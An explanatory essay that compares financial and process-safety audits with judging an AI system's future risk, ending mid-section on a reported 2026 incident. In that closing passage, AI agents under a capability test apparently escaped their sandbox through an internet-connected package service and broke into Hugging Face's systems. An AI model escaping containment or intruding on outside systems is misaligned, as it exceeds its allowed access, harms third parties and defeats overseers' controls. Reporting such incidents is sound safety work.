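# Assurance of future risk in AI systems compared with financial audit

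## What does a financial audit establish, and what does it decline to say about the future?

Assurance gives people grounds to rely on a claim they cannot check themselves. Someone with access to the evidence examines it and writes a conclusion. The most familiar form is the financial audit, in which an independent accountant examines a company's accounts against published accounting rules and gives an opinion on them. Shareholders and lenders who never see the company's invoices rely on that opinion.

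Governments, companies and the public now want similar assurance for artificial intelligence, but about the future rather than the past. A hospital that installs an AI system wants to know what the system will do next month, including failures that have never happened and that nobody thought to test for. This is a question about forward-looking risk, which is the chance and severity of harm that a system may cause in future.

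Policymakers compared AI assurance with financial audit early on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency for telecoms and internet policy, did so in a report on AI accountability. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the assurance system for accounts as "an obvious referent for AI assurance". The accounting firm PwC had told the agency to treat financial reporting as the gold standard.

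An audit checks statements about a period that has closed, mostly from records that already exist, and nobody can inspect next year's records. But auditors also have to consider the future. Companies ask them to examine forecasts and climate targets, and every set of accounts depends on a judgment about whether the business will still be trading in a year. The profession has rules for all of this, which strictly limit what an auditor may sign.

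### From management's claims to an opinion

Suppose a distributor of machine parts closes its books on 31 December with a pre-tax profit of £20 million. Its managers prepare the accounts. When they write "owed by customers: £14 million", they imply that the customers exist, that they owe the money, that the list is complete and that most of them will pay. Auditors call these implied claims assertions. An audit tests them, so the auditor usually has nothing to audit if management has made no claims. NTIA describes audits as reviews of management's certified claims about both the company's figures and its controls.

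The auditor also needs criteria, which are agreed rules for measuring what is being audited. Without a rule, two honest accountants could disagree about whether the distributor earned its money when it shipped the parts or when the customer paid. In the United States, according to NTIA, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects the audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, oversees both boards.

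Materiality is the size of error above which a reader's decisions could change. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for auditors. Its staff's specimen reports, *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), treat misstatements as material if they "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions of users". Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which for the distributor is £1 million. The auditor therefore does not promise to find a £3,000 mistake in the stationery budget.

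An internal control is a procedure by which an organisation prevents or detects its own errors. At the distributor, a clerk may pay a supplier's invoice only after matching it to a purchase order and a delivery note. The auditor tests this control by picking paid invoices and looking for evidence that the clerk matched them. To test the transactions themselves, the auditor checks the amounts directly by writing to customers to confirm what they owe, counting stock in the warehouse, and tracing payments to the bank statement.

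The two kinds of test can give different results. A clerk may skip the matching and still pay the right sum, or may match an invoice to a forged delivery note. The specimen reports state that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error, because people who commit fraud may collude, forge documents or override the controls.

The IAASB was still inviting comments in August 2026 on proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence and on how auditors respond to risk, according to *International News*, a page from Singapore's institute of chartered accountants (ISCA).

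The wording of the conclusion an auditor signs depends on how much work supports it. Reasonable assurance is the high but not absolute level of confidence behind a positive opinion. Limited assurance is a lower level, and its conclusion is phrased negatively. The IAASB staff wrote an example of each for the same sustainability report by a fictional company. In the reasonable-assurance version, the practitioner (the standards' word for whoever does the assurance work) gives the opinion that the report "is fairly presented, in all material respects". In the limited-assurance version, the practitioner states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" otherwise, and must also describe the level of assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

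ISSA 5000, the IAASB's new standard for assurance on sustainability reports, defines reasonable and limited assurance by engagement risk, without attaching a number to either level. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk may stay higher, provided the work still raises readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" (both definitions as printed in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*, 2025).

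The IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022) defines engagement risk, in its standard on reviews of past accounts, as the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the accounts are materially misstated. Such a review gives limited assurance and consists mainly of asking people questions and checking whether the figures relate to one another plausibly.

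### The audit risk model

How much testing is enough? Auditors plan the work with a model that fits on one line:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would contain a material error if the company had no controls. It is low for cash at the bank and high for the value of parts that may never sell. Control risk is the chance that the company's own procedures fail to prevent or catch such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. The product of these three risks is the chance that a material error arises and gets past both the company and the auditor.

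The auditor can only assess the first two factors, inherent risk and control risk, because they belong to the company. The auditor can change the third, detection risk, by doing more or better work. Suppose the distributor's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and assesses inherent risk for stock at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the tests of controls go badly and the auditor decides not to rely on the controls at all, control risk rises to 100%, the permitted detection risk falls to 6.25%, and the auditor has to count much more stock.

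The percentages are only judgements, and many auditors use "high" and "low" instead. The model also multiplies the factors as if they were independent, but careless managers tend to produce both more errors and worse controls. The model is useful mainly because it shows in which direction auditors must adjust their work when one of the factors gets worse.

Audit risk is only the risk that the auditor gives a wrong opinion about the accounts. It can be very low even for a business heading for disaster, as long as the books are simple and the auditor has checked them well. People who want assurance about AI mostly want to know about the risk of disaster itself.

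### What 59 invoices can show

The distributor paid 40,000 supplier invoices last year. The auditor wants to know, without opening every file, whether clerks skipped the matching on fewer than 5% of them.

Suppose the true rate of skipped matches, which auditors call the deviation rate, were exactly 5%. An invoice drawn at random would be clean with probability 0.95, and all the invoices in a sample of n would be clean with probability 0.95 to the power n. This probability is about 0.051 for 58 invoices and about 0.048 for 59, the first value below 5%. So an auditor who draws 59 invoices at random and finds no deviation can state, at 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5%.

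The 95% describes the method. If the true deviation rate were 5% or more, fewer than one in twenty samples of 59 invoices would be free of deviations. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the controls are fine, though people often read it that way. A single deviation among the 59 raises the upper limit from just under 5% to about 7.8%, and an auditor who had planned to tolerate one deviation would have needed 93 invoices from the start. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 59 would do for four million invoices as well as for 40,000.

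The arithmetic is simple, but the result is valid only under certain conditions. The population has to exist, and the auditor needs a complete list of it, because an invoice kept off the ledger cannot be selected. The selection has to be random, so the auditor cannot use a box of files picked by the finance director. The auditor also has to define what counts as a deviation before looking at the files, including whether it is one when the clerk did the matching but signed a day late. Deciding this after seeing the file makes the calculation meaningless.

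When the conditions hold, the conclusion about last year's 40,000 invoices is strong. It applies to next year's invoices only if we also assume that the process stays the same, and the distributor may install new payment software on 2 January. The sample is also only large enough to bound the rate of fairly common deviations, since bounding the rate of much rarer failures requires much larger samples.

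### A forecast gets two conclusions and a disclaimer

In March the distributor asks a bank for a loan and attaches a forecast. It predicts that sales will grow by 8%, from £250 million to £270 million, and that a gross margin of 20% will yield £54 million. The bank wants someone independent to check the forecast before it lends.

Accountants call statements about events that have not yet happened prospective information. The international standard for examining it is ISAE 3400, included in the 2021 IAASB handbook. The standard distinguishes forecasts from projections. Managers base a forecast on what they expect to happen, while a projection, which start-ups tend to produce, includes hypothetical assumptions about events that may well not occur.

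The auditor's report on the distributor's forecast would contain two separate conclusions, one of which concerns the assumptions. The auditor looks at where the 8% growth figure came from, compares it with past growth and asks whether the company has the capacity to carry out the plans behind it. The standard gives the example of a company whose assumed sales exceed what its plant can produce, so the forecast has to include the cost of a bigger plant or of subcontractors. The auditor concentrates on the assumptions that would change the result most if they changed. The auditor also considers how accurate the managers' earlier forecasts were and why they missed, which is the closest the procedure comes to checking a track record.

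An auditor who examines a forecast normally gives only negative assurance, which means stating that nothing has come to light to suggest that the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The reason given in paragraphs 8 and 9 is the quality of the evidence. Evidence for an assumption about next year is mostly about the future too, and therefore "speculative in nature". The auditor may struggle to be satisfied enough to give positive assurance, but may give it if satisfied.

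The other conclusion concerns preparation, meaning whether the numbers follow from the assumptions and whether the company has applied proper accounting principles, the same ones as in its past accounts. The auditor gives a full positive opinion on this because the auditor can check a document that already exists. For example, £250 million plus 8% is £270 million, and a fifth of that is £54 million, whatever happens to the market for machine parts.

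The auditor is "not in a position to express an opinion" on whether the company will achieve the forecast results, which is what the bank cares about most. In the model report, the auditor goes further and writes that "actual results are likely to be different from the forecast", perhaps by a material amount. The customer pays for the examination even though the signed report includes this warning.

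The report still gives the bank some protection against undisclosed guesses and spreadsheet errors. An auditor should refuse or abandon the job if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic, and should give an adverse opinion or withdraw if a significant assumption turns out to have no reasonable basis. The managers have to disclose the assumptions that matter and show how sensitive the results are to the uncertain ones, so the bank can see which assumptions it would have to accept to believe the £54 million figure.

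The auditor's conclusion is weaker still for a projection. The auditor does not need evidence for the hypothetical assumptions, but must be satisfied that they suit the projection's purpose and are not clearly unrealistic. The auditor states the hypothesis in the conclusion, after the words "assuming that", and warns that even if it comes true, the results will probably differ from the projection because other expected events often do not happen.

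A forecast should also not extend past the point where managers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. That period could be many years for a company that owns one building on a long lease, but it may be short for a new product, and the managers may have to break it into weeks or months.

### How Australia divides the same problem

The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ASAE 3450, *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2012), covers forecasts in share offers and similar documents. The 2012 text governed reporting periods that began between 1 July 2013 and 15 December 2022. It splits a forecast into three elements and sets the level of assurance for each.

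The practitioner may give only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a forecast and on the reasonableness of the forecast overall. The practitioner may give either limited or reasonable assurance that the forecast was prepared from those assumptions.

Under the Australian standard, a practitioner could not give positive assurance on assumptions, however good the evidence looked, whereas ISAE 3400 does not rule this out. But the Australian practitioner could also give a conclusion on the forecast as a whole, which the international report does not separately include. Under the AUASB definitions, a statement has reasonable grounds if it has "a sufficient objective foundation", and assumptions are expectations as at the date when the company prepares the forecast, so a forecast can have reasonable grounds and still be wrong by half.

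The similarities between the two standards seem more telling than their differences. Both treat the quality of a forecast as more than one question, and both provide stronger assurance on the part that someone can check today.

### Climate targets under ISSA 5000

Past and future are harder to separate in sustainability reports, where a company may disclose last year's emissions alongside its plan to reach net zero. ISSA 5000 covers both kinds of information. Practitioners must apply it to information for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and may adopt it sooner.

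Under this standard, the practitioner can give a single conclusion on the whole report, at either level of assurance. An opinion giving "reasonable assurance" may therefore cover a report that contains a plan for 2040. The Accountant's *CAANZ, ACCA publish case study* quotes Antonis Diolas of ACCA, a global accountancy body, who said that this kind of assurance relates to how the company prepared and disclosed the information, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". ACCA and its Australian and New Zealand counterpart produced worked guidance on this point, using a fictional company with a net-zero target. According to the summary in AB magazine's *Get ready for ISSA 5000*, the practitioner can give confidence that the company used suitable criteria and explained its key assumptions and uncertainties.

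The drafters evidently expected readers to misunderstand the assurance report. The New Zealand standard setter, XRB, recorded late additions to the report's wording that make clear the practitioner is "not assuring the outcome of forward-looking information".

The IAASB staff's two specimen reports, one giving limited assurance and the other reasonable assurance, concern an imaginary company's climate transition plan. Both tell users that the plan includes hypothetical assumptions about events that are "not necessarily expected to occur", and caution them not to use it for other purposes. This warning comes almost word for word from ISAE 3400 and is identical in both reports, even though the practitioner does far more work for reasonable assurance. The extra work gives users more confidence in the report as a description, but neither report gives an opinion on whether the plan will succeed.

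Under paragraph 179 of ISSA 5000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, the practitioner must also consider whether management's judgements point to bias "even if they are individually reasonable". This matters for any forward-looking claim. A company could choose defensible figures for energy prices, the pace of new technology and customer demand, each from the optimistic end of its range. The plan as a whole would still be unrealistic. If the managers meant to mislead, the bias counts as fraud.

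### The future inside ordinary accounts

Even historical accounts depend on assumptions about the future. The distributor values its warehouse shelving at £3 million because it expects to use it for years. In a forced sale, the shelving might fetch a tenth of that. The accounts assume that the business will continue for the foreseeable future and pay its debts in the normal course of trade, which accountants call the going concern assumption. If this assumption is wrong, many of the other figures no longer hold.

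Managers assess whether the company can continue as a going concern, and the auditor evaluates that assessment. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), requires the auditor to examine the managers' method, significant assumptions and data without favouring evidence that agrees with them. If there are signs of trouble, the auditor must also evaluate whether the managers' plans for dealing with it are sufficient and feasible, and whether the managers intend to carry them out and are able to do so.

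The auditor then decides whether a "material uncertainty" exists, meaning events or conditions that may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to continue. If it exists and the accounts disclose it adequately, the auditor gives a clean opinion, even though the company may be close to failure, and adds a separate section that draws attention to the uncertainty. If the disclosure is inadequate, the auditor gives a qualified or adverse opinion. The auditor also gives an adverse opinion if the accounts wrongly use the going-concern basis, for instance when liquidation is the only realistic course left.

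If the auditor finds no material uncertainty, the revised standard requires the report to say so, and to add that the conclusion is based on evidence up to the date of the report and is "not a guarantee". Paragraph 7 explains that the auditor "cannot predict such future events or conditions". Readers therefore cannot treat the absence of a warning as a promise that the company will survive, and companies have collapsed after audit reports that contained no such warning.

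The rule changed partly because of those collapses. Announcing the revision, the IAASB (2025) cited corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities, and its chair hoped to narrow the "expectation gap" between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. Auditors must now evaluate management's assessment even if they have seen no sign of trouble. The assessment must also extend further into the future. *ASEB Circular 01*, from Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants (ICAP), explains that the twelve months used to run from the date of the accounts and now run from the day the company approves them.

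The distributor's 2027 accounts are approved on 30 April 2028. The old minimum period would have ended on 31 December 2028, eight months after approval, while the new one ends on 30 April 2029. The revision applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors of calendar-year companies do not have to apply it until the 2027 accounts.

The one-year period is deliberately short. According to the standard, uncertainty grows "significantly the further into the future" an event lies. This is why most accounting frameworks set a minimum period. The auditor must ask managers what they know about dangers beyond that period, but does not have to examine those dangers closely. Companies also tend to fail in familiar ways, which helps the auditor. The standard lists dozens of warning signs, from broken loan terms and lost customers to cyber attacks and outbreaks of disease. The list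 is not presented as complete, but an auditor who works through it is drawing on a very long record of other companies' failures.

Accounting estimates also involve predictions, on a smaller scale. Customers owe the distributor £14 million, some of which they will never pay, and the managers have to estimate the loss before anyone knows it. The auditor can retrace their calculation, or work out an independent range and see whether their figure falls inside it. Often the best evidence comes from waiting, because by the time the auditor signs in April, many of the December debts have either been paid or clearly gone unpaid. The auditor also compares last year's estimate with what customers went on to pay, which gives some idea of how accurate these managers' estimates are.

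An estimate that turns out to be wrong is not automatically an error in the accounts. ISA 570 states that later events may contradict a judgement that was reasonable at the time. If a healthy customer loses its factory to a fire in June and never pays, the accounts that the distributor approved in April were right. But if the managers knew in December that the customer was insolvent and booked the debt at full value, the accounts were wrong when they signed them.

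## When have clean audits been followed by failure?

In the UK, auditors usually gave no warning before a large company collapsed. A clean audit report does not guarantee that a company will survive, but most readers would still expect some warning of a large collapse.

*Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, examined the last audit report on each of the 250 largest publicly traded companies, by revenue, that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. About three in four of the reports gave a clean opinion with no going-concern warning. The description of the data suggests that a few of the companies were not listed on a stock exchange.

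The last accounts of 66 of these companies showed that they owed more than they owned, but auditors had given a going-concern warning about only 26 of them. Thirty-nine of the 66 had also made a loss, and auditors had warned about 20 of those. An auditor can have a good reason not to give a warning, such as a parent company's promise to cover the debts, but the 19 loss-making companies that received no warning still went into liquidation soon afterwards.

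Most of the 250 looked healthier than that. About 60% had reported no loss, and nearly three-quarters had more assets than debts. Auditors warned about roughly one in five of these companies, compared with two in five of the rest. In most of the 250 collapses, the headline figures either showed no obvious sign of trouble or were wrong. The auditor would have had to look elsewhere, for instance at loans about to fall due.

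A company's assessment can also be accurate for every month it covers but leave out the most dangerous one, because managers can choose a convenient period to assess. The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed going-concern reporting at a small group of companies. According to Brackley and colleagues, it found that some of the periods managers had chosen ended before a large debt repayment or a test of whether the company was meeting its loan terms.

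### A miss rate without a false-alarm rate

Brackley and colleagues argue that auditors should warn readily, because a warning means only that a serious doubt exists. They would expect a warning before almost every collapse, except where directors hid information or something unforeseen happened quickly.

An auditor could meet that standard by warning about every company, but the warnings would then be useless. Because the sample contains only companies that failed, it can show the miss rate (the share of failures that came without a warning) but not the false-alarm rate (the share of surviving companies that received one). False alarms also do harm, since a warning may scare off lenders and suppliers and help cause the company's collapse.

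Suppose 100 of 10,000 audited companies fail within a year, and auditors warned about 25 of those 100. If they also warned about 75 companies that survived, a quarter of all warnings came before a failure. If they warned about 1,000 survivors, only about one warning in forty did. The miss rate is 75% in both cases, so we cannot tell from the Sheffield figure which is closer to the truth.

The same example shows that a clean report gives little information about a rare event. About 0.8% of companies without a warning fail in either case, compared with 1% of all companies. A reader who relies on clean reports will be right more than 99% of the time, mostly because few companies fail in any given year.

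The comparison between audit firms is weaker evidence than the overall figure. KPMG had warned about 38% of its failed clients, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. Smaller firms had warned about only 17%, which counts against the idea that more competition would fix the problem. But the researchers caution that KPMG and Deloitte audited weaker companies in this sample, which are easier to warn about.

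ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, replied that audit quality had improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. Its chief executive, Alan Vallance, pointed to FRC inspections, which had found a growing share of good audits. The institute also complained that the researchers had neglected the role of company directors and the government, which had withdrawn planned reforms. One of these would have required directors to explain each year how the company was managing its risks over the short, medium and long term.

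This reply does not refute the three-in-four figure. Auditors may well have improved, but a single figure for 2010–2022 cannot show whether they have, since eight of those thirteen years came before Carillion's collapse. Inspection grades are not a good test of improvement either, because FRC inspectors judge whether an auditor did the work properly, not whether auditors warn before companies fail. Brackley and colleagues note that the grades improved up to 2017, just before Carillion's collapse exposed serious problems. The FRC also does not disclose which companies' audits needed improvement, so outsiders cannot check whether a well-graded audit came shortly before a collapse.

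Adam Leaver, who co-wrote the study, told ICAEW that he welcomed the changes since 2018. He also accepted that directors who commit fraud often take auditors by surprise.

### Texas City and Buncefield

Companies that handle dangerous materials audit their safety as well as their accounts. Safety auditors examine a company's safety management system, the procedures, roles and records it uses to control hazards. Allford's *The process safety audit* reports a survey of large multinationals belonging to the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body. More than half used only their own staff from other sites for these audits.

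*Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) describes an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, in the United States, on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, contrary to the written procedure. Alarms and instruments gave false indications, so nobody realised that the tower was too full. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

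The independent Baker Panel reviewed safety at BP's US refineries afterwards. The panel, which Allford quotes, found that auditors had mainly checked whether BP had the management systems the law required. BP did not appear to have used the audits to find out whether those systems were "delivering the desired safety performance".

Later that year, a fire broke out at a fuel depot at Buncefield, in England. Allford calls it the largest of its kind in peacetime Europe. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, similarly concluded that the audits there had focused on whether a system was in place and "did not test the quality of the systems". It also found that the auditors had not checked whether anyone was using the systems.

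At the machine-parts distributor, an audit like this would have confirmed that the company had a procedure for matching invoices, without checking whether the clerk followed it.

The clearest example is an insecticide plant where about 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped on 15 November 2014 and killed four workers. Gyenes recounts that an external auditor had passed the plant's gas detection system in 2007 simply because the plant had one, without assessing whether it could warn workers in time. On the day of the leak, the detectors sounded an alarm, but they were set to respond only above the limit in the relevant standard, and the alarms did not reach the staff.

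More time spent auditing does not seem to have helped. Between 2007 and the accident, the plant went through another external audit and six self-audits, and none of them led it to effectively correct its serious, long-standing problems. Some of the plant's own compliance audits lasted five times as long as the external audits, but extra days would not change the result if the auditor was only checking whether a detector existed.

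Auditors also have trouble seeing the most dangerous work. Start-ups and shutdowns are risky but infrequent, and Allford notes that audits rarely coincide with them. The Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. Most companies in Allford's survey let the audit team choose which equipment to inspect and whom to interview, and only some chose at random. Experienced auditors may find more faults by using their judgement, but they cannot use the result to put an upper limit on the fault rate in the rest of the plant, as the auditor with 59 random invoices could.

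### Forty-four accident reports

Two or three disasters could be unusual cases, so *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents. The researchers collected counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe something that did not happen but could have, such as "a competent audit would have found the corroded pipe" (an invented example). They used these statements to work out what investigators think an audit is for and how real audits had fallen short.

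They found nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups:

- Audits did not help people to understand threats accurately, because auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- Audits did not lead to timely action, because people dealt inadequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- Audits did not help managers to manage problems effectively, and people were confused about the purpose and scope of the audits.
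- Audits did not direct enough attention to threats. Auditors neglected critical hazards, or concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations.

The last group also includes what the researchers call "failing silently", when auditors miss a threat and praise the company's performance in the same report. This is probably the most harmful of the failures, because it gives managers a reason to stop looking for threats that they would not have had without an audit.

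*Audit masquerade*, another paper by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions, the repairs and changes a company makes after an audit. These actions are the main way an audit could make a plant safer. The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, discussed the paper with Hutchinson and listed the weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements among its themes. Hutchinson said that some audits were "very poorly calibrated to actually exploring and eliciting work", by which he meant day-to-day work and its risks.

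An administrative action can still be worth taking, since rewriting a confusing start-up procedure may prevent an explosion. But a company that mostly corrects documents after its audits has little reason to think its equipment is safer.

### Paperwork, open findings and reassured managers

*Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of safety audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) reports what staff said about audits during fieldwork, mainly in the chemical industry. They said auditing had become a routine in which experienced staff knew what answers would satisfy the auditors. Auditors look for signatures on inspection forms because a signature is tangible proof that a system is in place. Safety engineers also complained that auditors cared more about things like pedestrian crossings on the site than about the sensors and barriers that prevent a major accident.

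At one site, the researchers spent several days observing and interviewing, then compared their findings with the company's own audits. The site had a new director who made decisions differently. A younger specialist had replaced its experienced safety manager. Policies on subcontracting, training and recruitment had changed, and staff sometimes had to adapt procedures under pressure to produce. None of this was in the audits, because the auditors examined each part of the safety system separately and these changes cut across all of them.

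*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) points out that a company sometimes writes a safety document to get past an obstacle, such as a contract clause that stops work from starting without one. An auditor who finds that document on file learns that the company met the contract's requirement. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common this practice is.

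Texas City was different because people there had reported many problems before the explosion. Gyenes lists more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000–2001, which internal studies brought to management's attention. Later audits and studies found that awareness of hazards was inadequate. External auditors reported in 2003 and 2004 that the refinery did not investigate incidents properly. A few months before the explosion, an internal report warned that safety was not a priority and that there could be casualties within 12 to 18 months. The Baker Panel found that the audits as a whole concentrated on legal compliance, but some of them identified real dangers that managers did not follow up.

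A train crash in New Jersey in September 2016 killed one person and injured 114. HSM's *Why safety audits fail*, a trade press article, reports that federal auditors had already told the railway to provide emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on its trains, but these were missing on the day of the crash. They would not have prevented the crash, but they would have helped people after it.

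Audits can also reassure people who are far from the plant. Le Coze and Dupré found that the head office of one international group used audits as a main source of safety information and ranked its sites partly on that basis. Managers there considered audits effective, but safety engineers at the sites, who knew how the audits worked, had much less confidence in them. Allford cites another writer's warning that staff in a company with a declining safety culture soften bad news before it reaches senior managers, so the sites that most need attention may send head office the most reassuring reports.

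Audit scores make this worse. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) list several failures of safety audits, including "goal displacement", in which people start to work for the score and lose sight of safety. They conclude that auditing workplace safety systems has become a ritual and that people should at least treat it with caution.

### Michael Power and the spread of auditing

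Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, had already offered a broader explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that financial audit methods had spread into medicine, environmental policy and many other fields where they did not obviously work.

His argument begins with governments increasingly setting goals and leaving organisations to decide how to meet them, so governments needed some proof that the organisations were behaving responsibly. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a hospital treats its patients well or a factory is likely to explode, but can much more easily check whether either has a system for controlling these things. Auditors therefore check the system, and organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, with procedures, forms and signatures.

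The system then gradually replaces the thing it was supposed to control. Power, quoted by Le Coze and Dupré, writes that the system becomes "the primary external auditable object, rather than the output of the organisation itself". Auditors leave out the organisation's complexity because they could not finish their work otherwise, and they then produce what Power calls a certificate of comfort.

Power's argument fits Buncefield and the gas detectors very well, although he was not writing about chemical plants. It fits financial audit less well, because financial auditors also test the figures directly. They have difficulty with collapses mostly because they cannot inspect a business's future as they can its stock.

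Some evidence also counts against the strongest version of Power's view, that audits provide little besides comfort. Le Coze and Dupré discuss an earlier study of a safety rating scheme at a petrochemical company, in which Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the value of audits but doubted that the scheme would suit organisations that have to improvise constantly. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, says that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved very large reductions in harm after formal safety management became a legal requirement. Such safety management includes assurance, which checks whether controls are working, "honestly, not to produce comfort".

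That comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Aircraft, reactors and trains have also improved for reasons unrelated to auditing, so formal systems cannot be credited with the whole reduction. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal systems are only for show.

### Hindsight, and the accidents that never happened

Hindsight seriously weakens almost all the evidence from disasters. An investigator who knows that a tower overflowed can search back through years of records for every document that mentioned the problem. The auditor had the same documents among thousands of others and did not know which ones would matter. Le Coze and Dupré call this the retrospective fallacy, a term they take from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

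Investigators also tend to assume from the start that some safety control failed. French and Steel (2017) write in *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture* that a good investigator wants to understand how the system was meant to control the risk and "how this control failed when put to the test". This approach is sensible, but it makes a finding against the audits more likely. The 44 reports that Hutchinson and colleagues analysed therefore show what investigators believe an audit could have done, and nobody can test whether a better audit would have prevented the accidents.

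The sample is also one-sided in the same way as the sample of 250 companies. If an auditor finds a corroded pipe and the plant replaces it, there is no explosion and no accident report. Even if audits prevented nine out of ten major accidents, researchers who read the reports on the rest would find an audit that had missed something in nearly every case.

Warning signs are also common at plants that never explode. Le Coze and Dupré quote the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who observed that the background conditions found in disasters "would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not". An auditor who issued a warning whenever those conditions were present would do so almost everywhere.

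So we cannot learn from the accident reports how often audits fail, or whether plants with audits are safer than plants without them. Someone would have to compare accident rates at similar plants with different kinds of audit, and major accidents are so rare that the comparison would need many plants and many years.

The evidence about how auditors work is stronger, because some of it does not depend on knowing the outcome. It was a mistake to pass the gas detectors in 2007 just because they existed, and it would have been a mistake even if no gas had ever leaked. Le Coze and Dupré saw the same reliance on paperwork during fieldwork at plants in normal operation. The study of 327 corrective actions is also less open to hindsight bias than the study of accident reports, because companies normally write such actions before anyone knows whether an accident will follow.

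### Practitioners who would repair the audit

People who work in process safety mostly do not want to abandon audits. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a 2014 survey from Allford's master's dissertation, aimed at about 70 professionals at companies with major hazards. Around 86% of respondents considered internal auditing effective. About 70% rejected the idea that a major accident after an audit means the audit failed, and about 60% thought people too often expect more from audits than audits can deliver.

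These respondents were judging their own profession's work, so the 86% is weak evidence that audits are effective. Their view of accidents has some merit, because an audit is a sample taken at one moment and a single accident does not disprove its value. But if no accident ever counts against an audit, companies need some other way to discover that their audits are poor.

Several suggested changes to audits address the failures described above. Allford mentions a company that gives its sites only 24 hours' notice of an audit, which leaves little time to tidy the files. Staff who spoke to Le Coze and Dupré preferred auditors who do the same job at another plant, because they go straight to the important equipment and are harder to satisfy with paperwork.

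Gyenes wants auditors to watch what operators actually do, and wants companies to evaluate the quality of their safety programmes as well as their compliance. She says managers should track each finding until someone has verified that the repair achieves what the auditor intended. She also advises against auditing too often, because staff who are tired of audits start to ignore the results, and suggests a full audit every five years. A plant can change a lot in that time, so the interval only makes sense if the site keeps checking itself between audits. The companies in Allford's survey regarded this continuous self-assessment as the foundation of auditing.

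Gyenes also tells managers to be suspicious of any audit report that contains only positive findings. The plant may be excellent, or the auditors may have missed problems, and the report alone does not show which.

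## How does judging an AI system's future risk differ from checking accounts?

Suppose a hospital wants to install an AI system that drafts discharge letters for doctors to sign. An independent assessor has to judge whether the hospital can rely on it over the coming year. The assessor can copy much of what the distributor's auditor does, such as selecting items at random and asking for evidence, but the two jobs differ in important ways.

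| | The distributor's accounts | The hospital's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Managers' statements about a closed year | How the system will behave in use |
| Who defines an error | A public standard setter | Often the developer, the buyer or the assessor |
| Whether the population exists | Yes: 40,000 paid invoices | No: next year's patients have not yet arrived |
| Whether outside records can confirm the conclusion | Yes: banks and customers keep their own | Only after the event, if at all |
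| Whether one error can outweigh all others | Seldom, because errors add up in pounds | Yes, if a letter leads to a death |
| When a wrong conclusion shows | Often within months, as customers pay or default | At once, years later or never |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. The distributor's accounts also contain estimates about the future, and the hospital can also compare old letters with patients' records. But the assessor cannot draw a random sample of next year's letters. The nearest substitute is a sample of cases from last year, which will not include anyone taking a drug that comes onto the market in March.

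Errors in accounts can also cancel out. If the distributor overstates its stock by £200,000 and understates what customers owe by the same amount, its profit is still correct. But if an AI system writes a letter telling a patient to take ten times the right dose, ten thousand good letters do not make up for it.

A clean record is also weak evidence that controls work. In *Talking About Internal Audit Assurance*, Marks asks whether the fact that nobody has broken into your home proves that you locked the doors whenever you went out. He wants internal auditors to spend less time on past transactions and to examine whether controls will handle current and future risks.

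### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. But the agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted, and this service was connected to the internet.

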